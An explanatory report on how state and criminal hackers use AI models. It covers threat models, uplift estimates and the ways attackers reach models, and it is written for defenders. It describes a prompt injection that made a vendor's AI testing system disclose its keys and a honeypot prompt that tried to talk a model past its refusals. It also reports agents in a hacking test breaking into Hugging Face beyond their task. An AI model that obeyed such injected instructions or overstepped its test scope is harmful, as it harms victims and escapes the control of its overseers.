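# State-Sponsored and Criminal Use of Advanced AI for Hacking: Threat Models and How Developers Assess Them

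## How hacking works, and what a threat model contains

State-sponsored and criminal hackers now use advanced AI models to help break into computer systems. These are mostly the same general-purpose language models that office workers and programmers use. They can write and explain code, summarise documents and, with the right software around them, operate a computer. The ability to find software weaknesses helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so a developer cannot easily remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one. Before releasing a model, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore try to judge how much it would help attackers and which safeguards it needs.

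The concern is based on actual cases as well as forecasts. In November 2025, Google (2025) reported that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran and China had tried to use AI at stages ranging from early research on a target to data theft. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds Russia to that list. Also in November 2025, Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which the attackers had an AI model carry out much of the intrusion.

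### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a criminal group wants money and picks a mid-sized hospital as its target, because hospitals hold sensitive records and cannot stay offline for long. The group then finds out which staff appear on the hospital's website, which systems can be reached from the internet, and which company supplies the appointment portal. It also gathers what it will need, such as rented servers, malicious software and perhaps a list of stolen passwords from a criminal market.

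Next the group has to get in. It might trick an employee into giving up a password, log in with one it has bought, or use a flaw in the portal. Any of these may give it little at first, such as one receptionist's computer with that receptionist's permissions. Much of the work comes afterwards. The intruders make sure they can return if someone restarts the machine, look for an administrator's password, map the network, and move from computer to computer until they reach the patient records and the backups. Throughout, they have to avoid or disable the hospital's security software.

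Once there, they copy the records to their own servers, then encrypt the hospital's versions with software called ransomware so that staff cannot open them. The group demands payment, threatening otherwise to leave the systems locked and publish the records. A spy service that entered the same hospital, perhaps for a politician's medical file, would take much the same route but would encrypt nothing. It would copy the file quietly, keep its access for as long as it could, and report to its government.

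Security workers share a vocabulary for these steps called MITRE ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The catalogue separates tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each point, from techniques, which are the methods for reaching them. MITRE currently lists 15 tactics for attacks on ordinary office networks. In the hospital case, two cover the preparation and one covers getting in. Nine cover the work inside the network, from running malicious code to hiding from the defenders, and the last three are collecting the data, removing it and doing damage. Studies from before April 2026 count 14 tactics because MITRE split one of them, Defense Evasion, into two that month (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points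 out that attackers skip some tactics and return to others several times, so the order is only a guide.

The flaw in the hospital's portal could be a zero-day or an N-day. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. Once the flaw becomes public it is an N-day, and the many systems whose owners have not yet installed a fix are at risk. An exploit is the code or method that uses a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. TechTarget's glossary entry *zero-day (computer)* also distinguishes the flaw from the exploit. The hospital can only hope to notice an intruder who uses a zero-day, or limit how far he gets. It can protect itself from an N-day if it acts in time, but attackers can read the same public notice that warns the hospital. A model that quickly turned these notices into working exploits would be dangerous even if it never found a new flaw.

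### Advice and action

A hacker can use a model as an adviser. He describes what he sees on the hospital's network, the model suggests a command, and he types it in, reads the result and asks again. He has to carry out every step himself and know enough to notice when the advice is wrong.

An agent, by contrast, is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. It runs commands itself, reads the output and chooses what to do next. Much of the difference comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to chain steps together. Depending on the scaffolding, the same model can advise a hacker or carry out the hacking itself, so a developer that tests a model without good scaffolding may underestimate what it can do.

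The change matters because an attacker who uses AI only as an adviser is still limited by how fast he can work and how much he understands. Fully autonomous systems could work around the clock on many targets at once, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, three Anthropic researchers, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), expect that scaffolding will come to distinguish the most dangerous attackers from the rest. They also found that MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue had no entries for an agent that links the stages of an attack or changes course without a human decision. MITRE has since begun to adapt the catalogue, and its October *Updates* (2026) list new AI-related techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

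The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment from early 2026, concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* lists the failures behind that conclusion: agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and could not recover from simple errors. The conclusion is probably now out of date. By September, OpenAI had judged that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without anyone guiding each step. Finding and exploiting flaws is only part of an intrusion like the one at the hospital, but OpenAI also had to account for a real break-in, in which agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that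 hosts AI models.

No criminal or spy service directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. That separates the break-in from state-sponsored and criminal hacking, in which people supply the intent and the model supplies some of the ability. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model as capable as Astra needs safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. These safeguards overlap but differ in emphasis. Against malicious users, a developer can screen requests, close accounts and train the model to refuse. To guard against an agent that oversteps its task, the developer needs better training in respecting limits, isolated test networks and monitoring that can stop the agent. The developer needs these protections during its own internal work, before any customer has access.

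### The parts of a threat model

Developers assess misuse through threat modeling, a method borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. A threat model is a structured description of who could cause harm, what access and abilities they would have, what they would target, and how severe the harm could be. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the worst outcomes, using past disasters such as the NotPetya malware attack as a guide, and then writing concrete scenarios that each specify an attacker, a flaw, a method, a sequence of stages and an estimated impact.

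Practice varies in how finely to divide the account. Murray and colleagues, whose team came mainly from the research organisation SaferAI, sort their scenarios by actor, target and "vector", meaning the route of the attack. They argue that the attacker's intent and the strength of the defences largely follow from those. For judging an AI release it helps to use five parts:

- **Actor**: the person or group, with its motive and resources.
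- **Access**: how the actor reaches a capable model. This might be a paid account, or an open-weight model, whose published parameters allow anyone to run and modify it without the developer's supervision.
- **Ability**: what the actor can do with the model's help, given the skills it already has.
- **Target**: the organisation under attack and how well it defends itself.
- **Harm**: what follows if the attack succeeds.

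Two of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues developed show how much the answers can differ. Everything below follows their descriptions except the access row and the remarks on what a model might add, which are this report's own illustrations.

| Part | A novice extorting a small firm | A state service entering a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One to three people with about $10,000, who want money | A leading state hacking institution, which wants the option of cutting power in a future crisis |
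| Access | An ordinary paid account, or an open-weight model | Accounts under false identities, or an open-weight model on its own computers |
| Ability | Can buy stolen passwords; a model might help find and remove the valuable data | Already holds a zero-day and can move from office computers to control systems; a model might save expert time |
| Target | A small clinic, law firm, school or regional bank with sensitive data | A regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers and defences that look better on paper than they are |
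| Harm | Stolen records, and a demand for payment to keep them private | Outages of hours to days for tens of thousands of customers, with effects on hospitals, telephone networks and factories |

The small firm's case has close precedents. Murray and colleagues cite the breach of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, after which a hacker was imprisoned for blackmailing patients. The grid scenario combines elements of several past operations, and its harm may come long after the break-in, because the state wants to keep the ability to cause an outage in reserve. A developer that assessed only whether its model could teach a beginner would learn a good deal about the risk to the small firm but very little about the risk to the grid.

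Each entry in such a table is a disputable assumption. Access is the one that developers can influence most directly. Murray and colleagues pessimistically assume that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified an open-weight model. They measure harm only as economic loss in dollars so that they can compare scenarios, though they accept that attacks also cause psychological and physical damage and can kill people. Their measure is therefore better suited to the extortion of a law firm than to a power cut at a hospital, where more of the harm is not economic.

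Ability needs the closest examination, because an attack has many steps and help matters most at the step the attacker is least likely to complete. Murray and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that an attacker must succeed at every tactic in the scenario. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of four but only a 10% chance of completing the fifth. The whole attack then succeeds about 6.6% of the time (0.9⁴ × 0.1). A model that makes one of the easy steps certain raises that figure to about 7.3%, while one that raises the chance at the hard step to 50% raises it to about 33%. Real attackers can retry and improvise, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why the Frontier Model Forum urges developers to find the bottlenecks and concentrate their safeguards there. It also shows why a long list of tasks that a model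 can do is, by itself, weak evidence of danger.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than without it, in speed, scale or difficulty of target. It can take three forms. More people may become able to attack, because the model supplies knowledge they lack. Each attacker may attack more often, because the model does work that used to take their time. Or attackers may reach harder targets, as when a gang that used to extort small clinics breaks into a large hospital group. Marginal risk is a narrower quantity, the harm that one release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other available tools and models.

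The forms are easier to tell apart in the formula behind the risk models of Murray and colleagues:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $2 million a year. Adding another 100 such groups would double it to $4 million, and if all 200 groups also made twice as many attempts, it would reach $8 million. If the original 100 groups instead targeted larger firms, where only 1% of attempts succeed but each success costs $1 million, expected harm would be $10 million. The number of successful attacks would fall from 20 to 10, so someone who only counted incidents would wrongly conclude that the problem was shrinking.

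Murray and colleagues combine the number of attackers and the number of attempts into "volume uplift", which is the product of the two with AI divided by the product without it. They have no simple formula for harder targets. Instead, they model a ransomware crew attacking two sizes of company and a state service attacking two sizes of electricity supplier, and look for signs that AI shifts attacks towards the larger victim. They track the chance of success separately, as "efficacy uplift". This increases the other forms of uplift, since attackers who fail less often waste less effort and their profits may draw in newcomers.

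Developers have not settled how to weigh these forms against each other. The Frontier Model Forum's list of open questions includes how to treat uplift that adds up across a population of novices, compared with uplift that lets a single actor carry out one very large attack. A model that helped only slightly with each of ten thousand small frauds could do more total damage than one that helped a spy service break into a single power company. A test of what one user can achieve with the model would not reveal that combined damage.

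## Who the attackers are and what they lack

A model helps an attacker most when it supplies something the attacker is short of. A ransomware crew with good hackers but too few of them gains from extra labour, while an unskilled teenager gains from expertise. Attackers may also need things no model can supply, such as a bribed employee inside the target or a way to spend a ransom without getting caught.

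### Aims, resources and limits

State intelligence and military services want secrets, the ability to disrupt an enemy's power or transport in a crisis and, in North Korea's case, money. Most have ample funds and skilled people compared with criminals. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, says that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and that the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Even so, expert time is limited, and AI could save much of it by searching for flaws, translating documents and sorting stolen files. It cannot recruit an official who will plug in a device, or make a government more willing to be caught. A service that is caught may lose years of access and face sanctions, so it may hold back from attacks it has the tools to carry out.

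States also draw on contractors and students. A consultant at the security firm SentinelOne told Infosecurity Magazine that China has spent a decade training hackers and promoting hacking competitions. Such people may be talented, but they lack an intelligence service's servers and stock of working exploits. AI can help with the exploits. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, undergraduates at a Chinese university helped run an automated search that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. AI cannot give students legal protection or knowledge of which targets a ministry cares about, but a government would want a dozen such flaws even if the person who held them did not work for it.

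Ransomware and extortion crews want money, and the better ones are run like businesses. They are limited by labour, because someone has to work through each victim's network and sort the stolen data. AI can do part of that work quickly. For example, hackers linked to the ShinyHunters crime group went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The crew still has to launder the ransom, trust its own members not to inform on it, and persuade victims that paying will help. If those are the main bottlenecks, faster break-ins will increase the amount of data stolen more than they increase income.

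A low-skilled individual may want money, status or to see whether he can do it. He lacks expertise and infrastructure, and often doesn't speak the victim's language. A model can write him a fluent email or explain why a command failed, but it cannot supply accomplices to move the money. A beginner who follows its advice on avoiding detection also may not know when he has made a mistake.

Politically motivated hackers, or hacktivists, want attention for a cause. They tend to have limited skill and few people. Because they want their attacks to be noticed, fear of discovery restrains them less than it restrains a spy service, although they still risk prison if someone identifies them. One hacktivist in Anthropic's cases worked alone and used stolen keys to AI accounts to target European political parties.

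Commercial spyware vendors sell governments the means to break into phones and computers, so a state with few hackers of its own can buy abilities that it could not develop. The vendors are short of working exploits, which lose their value once the software's maker fixes the flaw. A model that found replacements quickly would reduce their largest technical risk. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects the industry to build AI into its products. The vendors would still need customers, and they would still need governments at home and abroad to tolerate the trade.

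### Two published scales

RAND ranks attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), meaning the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
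| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

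The levels describe operations, so one organisation can appear at several of them. A capable gang that attacks many targets at random is working at OC1, and the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

RAND built the scale to help AI companies protect their models from theft. With 32 experts, it scored how likely 38 methods of attack were to succeed at each level against an average technology company with basic security, from 1 (at most a 20% chance) to 5 (above 80%). Finding and exploiting a single zero-day scores 1 for an amateur (OC1), 2 at OC2, 4 at OC3 and 5 above that. Bribing someone inside the company scores 1 at the two lowest levels and at least 4 at the other three. A model that finds flaws could raise the amateur's zero-day score a good deal but would barely change the bribery score. The scores for states are the least certain, because RAND's experts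 agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 and, as RAND warned, most advanced state operations never become public.

RAND has not revised the definitions. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint them in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and apply them to the theft of research ideas, but some of the scores differ. In 2024, tampering with the outside code that a company builds into its software scored 1 for amateurs, whereas the newer study rates software supply-chain attacks high at every level. The two studies asked different experts about different thefts, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the high ratings to the ease of exploiting open-source software, not to AI. The bigger problem is that the scale measures what an attacker spends. If $1,000 of computing now buys work that used to take a professional several weeks, an attacker with an OC1 budget may achieve more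 than the OC1 level suggests.

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by Britain's NCSC in January 2024, estimated how much AI would help three classes of attacker over the next two years. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
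|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Removing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

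In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* shifted the emphasis from phishing to software flaws. The NCSC expected the most significant development to come from using AI to find and exploit these flaws, and noted that the time between a flaw's announcement and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days. It judged that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Most other groups would use commercial and open-source models, and novices would gain "from a low base". It also judged that advanced attacks were unlikely to be fully automated from start to finish before 2027, so skilled people would have to stay involved.

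The NCSC replaced that forecast in November 2026 with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports two judgements from the agency's annual review: Russia and China are highly likely to use AI more routinely by that year, and AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure. The agency still thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that no use of AI the agency had seen in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible. Within a month, however, the agency warned of a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability. The 2025 forecast is now more useful as a record of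 expectations than as a guide to 2027.

### Whether novices or experts gain most

Some people expect AI to help novices most, because it supplies the skill they lack. Others expect it to help experts most, because experts can tell a model what to do and notice when it is wrong.

The British assessments partly support each side. The highest rating in the 2024 table is for phishing by the least skilled class, but the table shows no gain for that class in moving through a network, which is much of the work of an intrusion. The table also gives novices a moderate gain in malware and exploits, whereas in the surrounding text the NCSC expected any gain in this area to stay with attackers who are already capable. Resale probably explains the difference. The NCSC expected capable groups to build AI tools and sell them to anyone willing to pay, in which case a novice gains from an expert's use of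 AI as much as from his own.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 gave better evidence for the view that AI helps expert attackers more than beginners. Its agents made simple errors that kept them from finishing long attacks alone. An experienced hacker would spot and correct these errors, while a beginner might not know that anything had gone wrong. Guru and colleagues expect scaffolding to distinguish the most dangerous attackers, which also favours experts, at least while good scaffolding takes skill to build. But the advantage of being able to correct a model shrinks as the model needs less correction. OpenAI's judgement of Astra suggests that this is happening in finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which is one difficult part of the work.

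Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 are the best recent evidence for the novice camp. The company said a hacktivist, loosely organised criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It also said it had picked its most notable cases, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence about the typical user. Not all of these attackers were beginners, since the state operator had a custom set of hacking tools and the criminals belonged to an established scene.

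Rare skill may also matter less than the argument assumes. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. Even state-linked intruders often used flaws that the victim could have fixed. A novice who can exploit such openings does not need a spy service's expertise to get in, though he may need it afterwards.

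Part of the disagreement is about what "most" means. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a $20,000 theft from 1% to 5% per attempt, and a skilled crew's chance of completing a $2 million theft from 10% to 15%. The novice succeeds five times as often and the crew only one and a half times as often. Yet expected harm rises by $800 per novice attempt and $100,000 per crew attempt, so it takes 125 novice attempts to add as much harm as one crew attempt. Novices could still do more damage in total if enough of them tried. On present evidence, experts gain more per attack but novices gain more relative to where they started, and the novices' gain should grow as agents need less supervision.

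### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

Chinese groups mainly seek long-term, hidden access to the governments and infrastructure of rivals such as the United States, Japan and Taiwan. Many experts think some of this access is meant for wartime sabotage. The head of the NCSC calls China's activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge that Britain faces. He says Russia's operations against British interests are part of a wider effort to apply pressure without open conflict. One of Anthropic's cases was a Russian-aligned campaign that spied on more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. North Korea differs from the other three states because it steals to earn revenue despite sanctions, as well as to gather intelligence, as the NCSC's 2024 review noted. The same review called Iranian hackers "aggressive" without giving them a single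 aim.

The attackers also differ in how much they depend on foreign models. China has the strongest domestic alternative, because its companies publish capable open-weight models, but Chinese groups still use American ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* (2026), Google caught two Chinese groups using its Gemini model, one to compile information on individuals and the other to plan tests of weaknesses in American targets. Google also found that an Iranian group used AI models to research people it planned to approach, and that a North Korean group, known for posing as recruiters, used Gemini to profile valuable targets. The Russian-aligned spy used Anthropic's Claude.

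This evidence comes largely from American companies, which see only their own models, so it does not establish that Iran, North Korea and Russia depend on American AI. When agents attacked organisations in Taiwan, researchers could not tell which model was running them, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The security firm F6 counted nine state-aligned groups that used AI against Russian organisations in 2026, compared with isolated cases the year before, according to the Russian news report *Гибридный заход* (CNews, 2026). The targets included factories, retailers, government bodies and the military sector. People directed all of these attacks, and F6 had not yet seen a fully autonomous one in practice. One of the nine groups, PhantomCore, began by stealing and destroying data but has moved since 2024 towards encrypting victims' systems for profit, so it is hard to classify as either a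 state or a criminal group.

### How investigators name a state

Investigators usually begin by grouping intrusions that seem to be the work of the same people. They look for servers the attackers have used before, code that resembles earlier malware, familiar habits inside a network, and signs of the attackers' language or working hours. Linking the group to a government is harder. Investigators ask who would want the stolen material, and governments may add intercepted messages or informants' reports that they cannot publish. Attackers can copy one another's tools and plant false clues, so careful analysts say how confident they are. The security firm TrendAI, for example, linked one intrusion that used an AI coding agent to a suspected Chinese group with only low confidence.

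Investigators used to take an elaborate operation as a sign of a state and a clumsy one as a sign of an amateur. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", according to CyberScoop. Other clues are weakening too. Models remove the spelling and translation mistakes that could give a foreign writer away. The Russian-aligned spy's agents rebuilt his malware whenever security products detected it, so less of the code stays the same for investigators to compare. F6 suspected that AI had helped write one group's script because of how its comments were formatted, but such traces suggest only that the author used a model, not who the author was.

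Motive and habits are more reliable clues to who an attacker is. Anthropic connected that spy to Russia because his behaviour matched Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and because his targets included military intelligence bodies and diplomats. AI companies also have records of what an account holder asked a model to do, but they have no such records for an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines. A developer that finds expert hacking on one of its accounts may therefore have to act before anyone knows whether the user is a spy, a criminal or a student.

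## How attackers get access to capable models

A developer's options for stopping a hostile user depend on how that user gets access to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on computers that they or their partners control. Customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can inspect a request, refuse it or close the account behind it. The developer can't do any of this once an attacker has a copy of the model on their own machine.

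### Accounts under a false name or purpose

The simplest way to get access is to sign up for an account. Attackers can then use the newest public model at the ordinary price, and only have to hide who they are or what they want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes propagandists who used foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to hide.

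A false purpose can be harder to spot than a false name, because the same request may be innocent when someone else makes it. Chinese hackers have told models to act as senior security auditors while they searched devices for flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In one fraud case that Anthropic investigated, a network of fake dating apps sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. The operators' instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

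Developers have the most control over this route. They can compare accounts, look at patterns over weeks and ask for proof of identity. Anthropic can demand such proof when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries it does not serve, including China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. Determined criminals can sometimes beat identity checks, though. One had software that opened accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and marketplaces and passed their verification. The same criminal also tricked real people into completing a check and then took over the verified session. The targets were not AI companies, but an AI company that relies on similar checks has a similar weakness.

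### Resellers and proxies

Someone in a country that a developer does not serve can buy access through a reseller, often called a "transfer station". The reseller forwards each request through one of its own accounts and returns the answer. Many customers are programmers who just want cheap AI, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The developer can still read the requests, but it sees the reseller's account instead of the person who sent them. If it closes that account, the reseller can move its customers to another. Anthropic therefore looks for signs that connect accounts and tries to trace them to one organisation. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

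Hackers use the same relay services. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the intruder whom TrendAI identified, with low confidence, as Chinese used them to reach Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, during a live break-in. This got the attacker around a regional ban. The agent explored the victim's network, stole passwords and moved between machines.

Buying from a reseller also carries risks for the attacker. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic logins. Other resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data, so a hacker who plans a break-in through one may leave a record of it with strangers. Some criminal products advertised as independent models run on commercial ones, so the companies behind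 those models could cut them off. Google found in February 2026 that one such underground service, Xanthorox, ran on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed.

### Stolen keys and sessions

An API key is a long password that a customer's software sends with each request so that the AI company knows whom to bill. A session token similarly identifies a person who has already logged in. Someone who steals either one can sell it or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the company's records will point to the owner instead of the attacker. According to Anthropic, the most common source of stolen keys is customers who accidentally leave them in public code, phone apps or websites.

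In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, targeted European political parties, media outlets, think-tanks and the targets' software suppliers. The attacker ran the month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, using a custom program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked which ones worked and rotated requests among them. The requests blended in with the key owners' normal traffic.

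Claude then helped at nearly every stage. Agents examined targets, reviewed code and checked findings from other AI models. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a program for running websites, and gained administrator access to at least four victims' sites without a password. The agents took about 140,000 records that included users' political opinions from a platform that manages political campaigns. At a media outlet, the hacktivist planted a script that profiled thousands of readers' browsers, and used it to search for the editors' logins. The hacktivist also infected another victim's backups, so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

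The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data. The data included details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors. The hacktivist combined this material with older leaks, including national health identifiers, in a search engine of tens of millions of rows. Visitors to its dark-web pages could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. The harm will continue as long as copies of the data circulate, even though Anthropic ended the hacktivist's use of Claude.

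Anthropic could see the requests in this case, but banning the account behind each key would have cut off a customer whose key had been stolen. The developer or the key's owner has to notice the theft and cancel the key, and the attacker can then switch to another stolen key.

Hackers can also buy stolen access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) calls the hijacking of someone else's paid access to a language model "LLMjacking". Underground shops that Google calls "LLM mixers" sell this access by sending customers' requests through a pool of stolen credentials. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that Google found such offers on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), prices ran from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies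 charge, and some of the models had their safeguards disabled.

One mixer sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a legitimate plan cost $100 to $250. ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* reports that Google linked the mixer to an attacker who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes a smaller customer, a software architect who was billed $25,000 for use he had never authorised.

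A single break-in can give attackers many keys. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, and decrypted stored settings from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces. The intruder searched for settings whose names matched AI companies' keys. Railway says it removed the intruder the day after the break-in began, but estimates that thieves ran up $740,000 in charges on the stolen keys, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. By the time that article was published, 15 platforms for AI developers had disclosed security incidents.

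An intruder may not need a key that already works with an AI model. In a case Google described to SecurityBrief US, someone entered a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for more computing power to run them.

These bills are good evidence of how much access thieves take, but not of how much of it is used for hacking. Many of the buyers probably want cheap AI for ordinary work, and Railway suspects that its customers' keys went to people copying commercial models.

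### Hijacked model servers

Some organisations run a model on their own server and leave it open to anyone on the internet. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated one of these unprotected servers. An attack tool found the decoy and sent it the full instructions meant for a real model.

The attacker instructed the model to look for new victims, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attacker. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. The attacker supplied about 74 tools and tried to overcome refusals by presenting the theft of secrets as routine programming and casting the model as a devoted companion.

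The decoy did not execute any of this, so Symantec learned what the attacker intended but not how often the tool succeeds elsewhere. The honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys, or probes for files that might contain passwords, so the number measures interest in exposed models rather than attacks.

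If the hijacked server connects to a company's paid account with an AI provider, the provider can still inspect the requests but attributes them to that company. If the server runs an open-weight model, only the server's owner can notice and stop the attack. The attacker avoids account bans in either case. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes an earlier campaign that searched for such exposed servers and resold access to them, so buyers did not have to find one themselves.

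### Vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes

Developers give some outside organisations access that the public does not have. An evaluator may test a model for dangerous abilities before release, and a security firm in a trusted-access programme may get hacking abilities that are blocked in the public version. An attacker who broke into one of these partners could gain a stronger model, weaker restrictions or both. The developer can limit and monitor each partner's access but still depends on the partner's security.

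A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 tried this route. The attacker used to break into hotel-booking and financial companies. They took about 26 gigabytes of data from one of these companies and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or sale.

The attacker then targeted AI companies and inserted malicious instructions into one vendor's automated system for testing AI. The system followed them and disclosed the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys to models from several AI companies. The attack software immediately switched to these keys, so the vendor paid for further attacks on itself and on unrelated targets.

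Next the attacker tried the same approach on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, adjusting it slightly for each. Software agents searched for weaknesses and tested them, partly under the attacker's direction and partly without supervision. The stated aim was to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys belonged to its customers and the attacker never got into Anthropic's own systems.

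This account covers one attacker and comes from the company whose model was the target. Still, the theft at the vendor worked, and the attacker could repeat the method with few resources. Developers now take partners' security more seriously in their plans. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that would run higher-risk tests on Astra, though these will help only if the organisations follow them.

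### Open-weight models

An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately needs no account, and the developer cannot revoke access to it. The main obstacle is cost, because the largest open models need expensive servers. This may be one reason criminals hijack other people's servers.

Private use leaves little trace, so the evidence is thin and counts of known cases will understate it. Railway says the intruder in its systems seems to have used models with their safety restrictions removed, but it has not published its evidence. Google found an attack server with Russian-language comments that was connected to both leading commercial models and models running locally, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports evidence that Chinese hackers have used models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to look for software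 flaws.

The further an open model trails the best closed ones, the more capability an attacker gives up by using it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated the overall gap at about four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks.

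A safeguard that works only on a hosted model therefore delays attackers. Suppose a closed model released in January is the first that can reliably turn security notices into working exploits, and its developer blocks every attempt to misuse it. If the gap between closed and open models holds, an open model with the same ability and no effective block will appear between May and August. In the meantime, software makers can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their products. The delay greatly helps a company that installs fixes within weeks, but it does much less for a hospital that hasn't updated its equipment for a year.

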